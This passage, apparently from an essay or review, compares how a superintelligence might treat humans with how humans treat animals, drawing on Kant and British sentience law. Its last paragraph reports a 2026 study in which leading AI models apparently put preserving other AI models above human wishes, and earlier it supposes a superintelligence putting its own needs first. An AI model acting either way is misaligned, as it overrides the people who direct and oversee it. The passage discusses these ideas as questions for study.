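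Even if the principle worked, the system would be protecting humans for its own sake, much as Kant wanted people to be kind to dogs for the sake of other humans. And if we can expect stronger minds to treat us about as well as we treat weaker ones, those of us who rely on the principle but buy eggs from caged hens have little reason to expect good treatment.

A superintelligence that followed both precaution and gradualism might treat humans much as humans now treat animals. British law has recognised lobsters and octopuses as sentient since 2022, largely as a precaution, and people in Britain still eat both. The superintelligence might likewise protect us from pointless cruelty but put its own needs first whenever they conflicted with ours.

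Van Belle has little confidence that such a system would favour its family, but cites a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues in which leading AI models seemed to put the preservation of other AI models above what humans wanted. A model could protect another model without believing that the other can suffer, so the study doesn't show how a model would weigh another model's pain against a human's.
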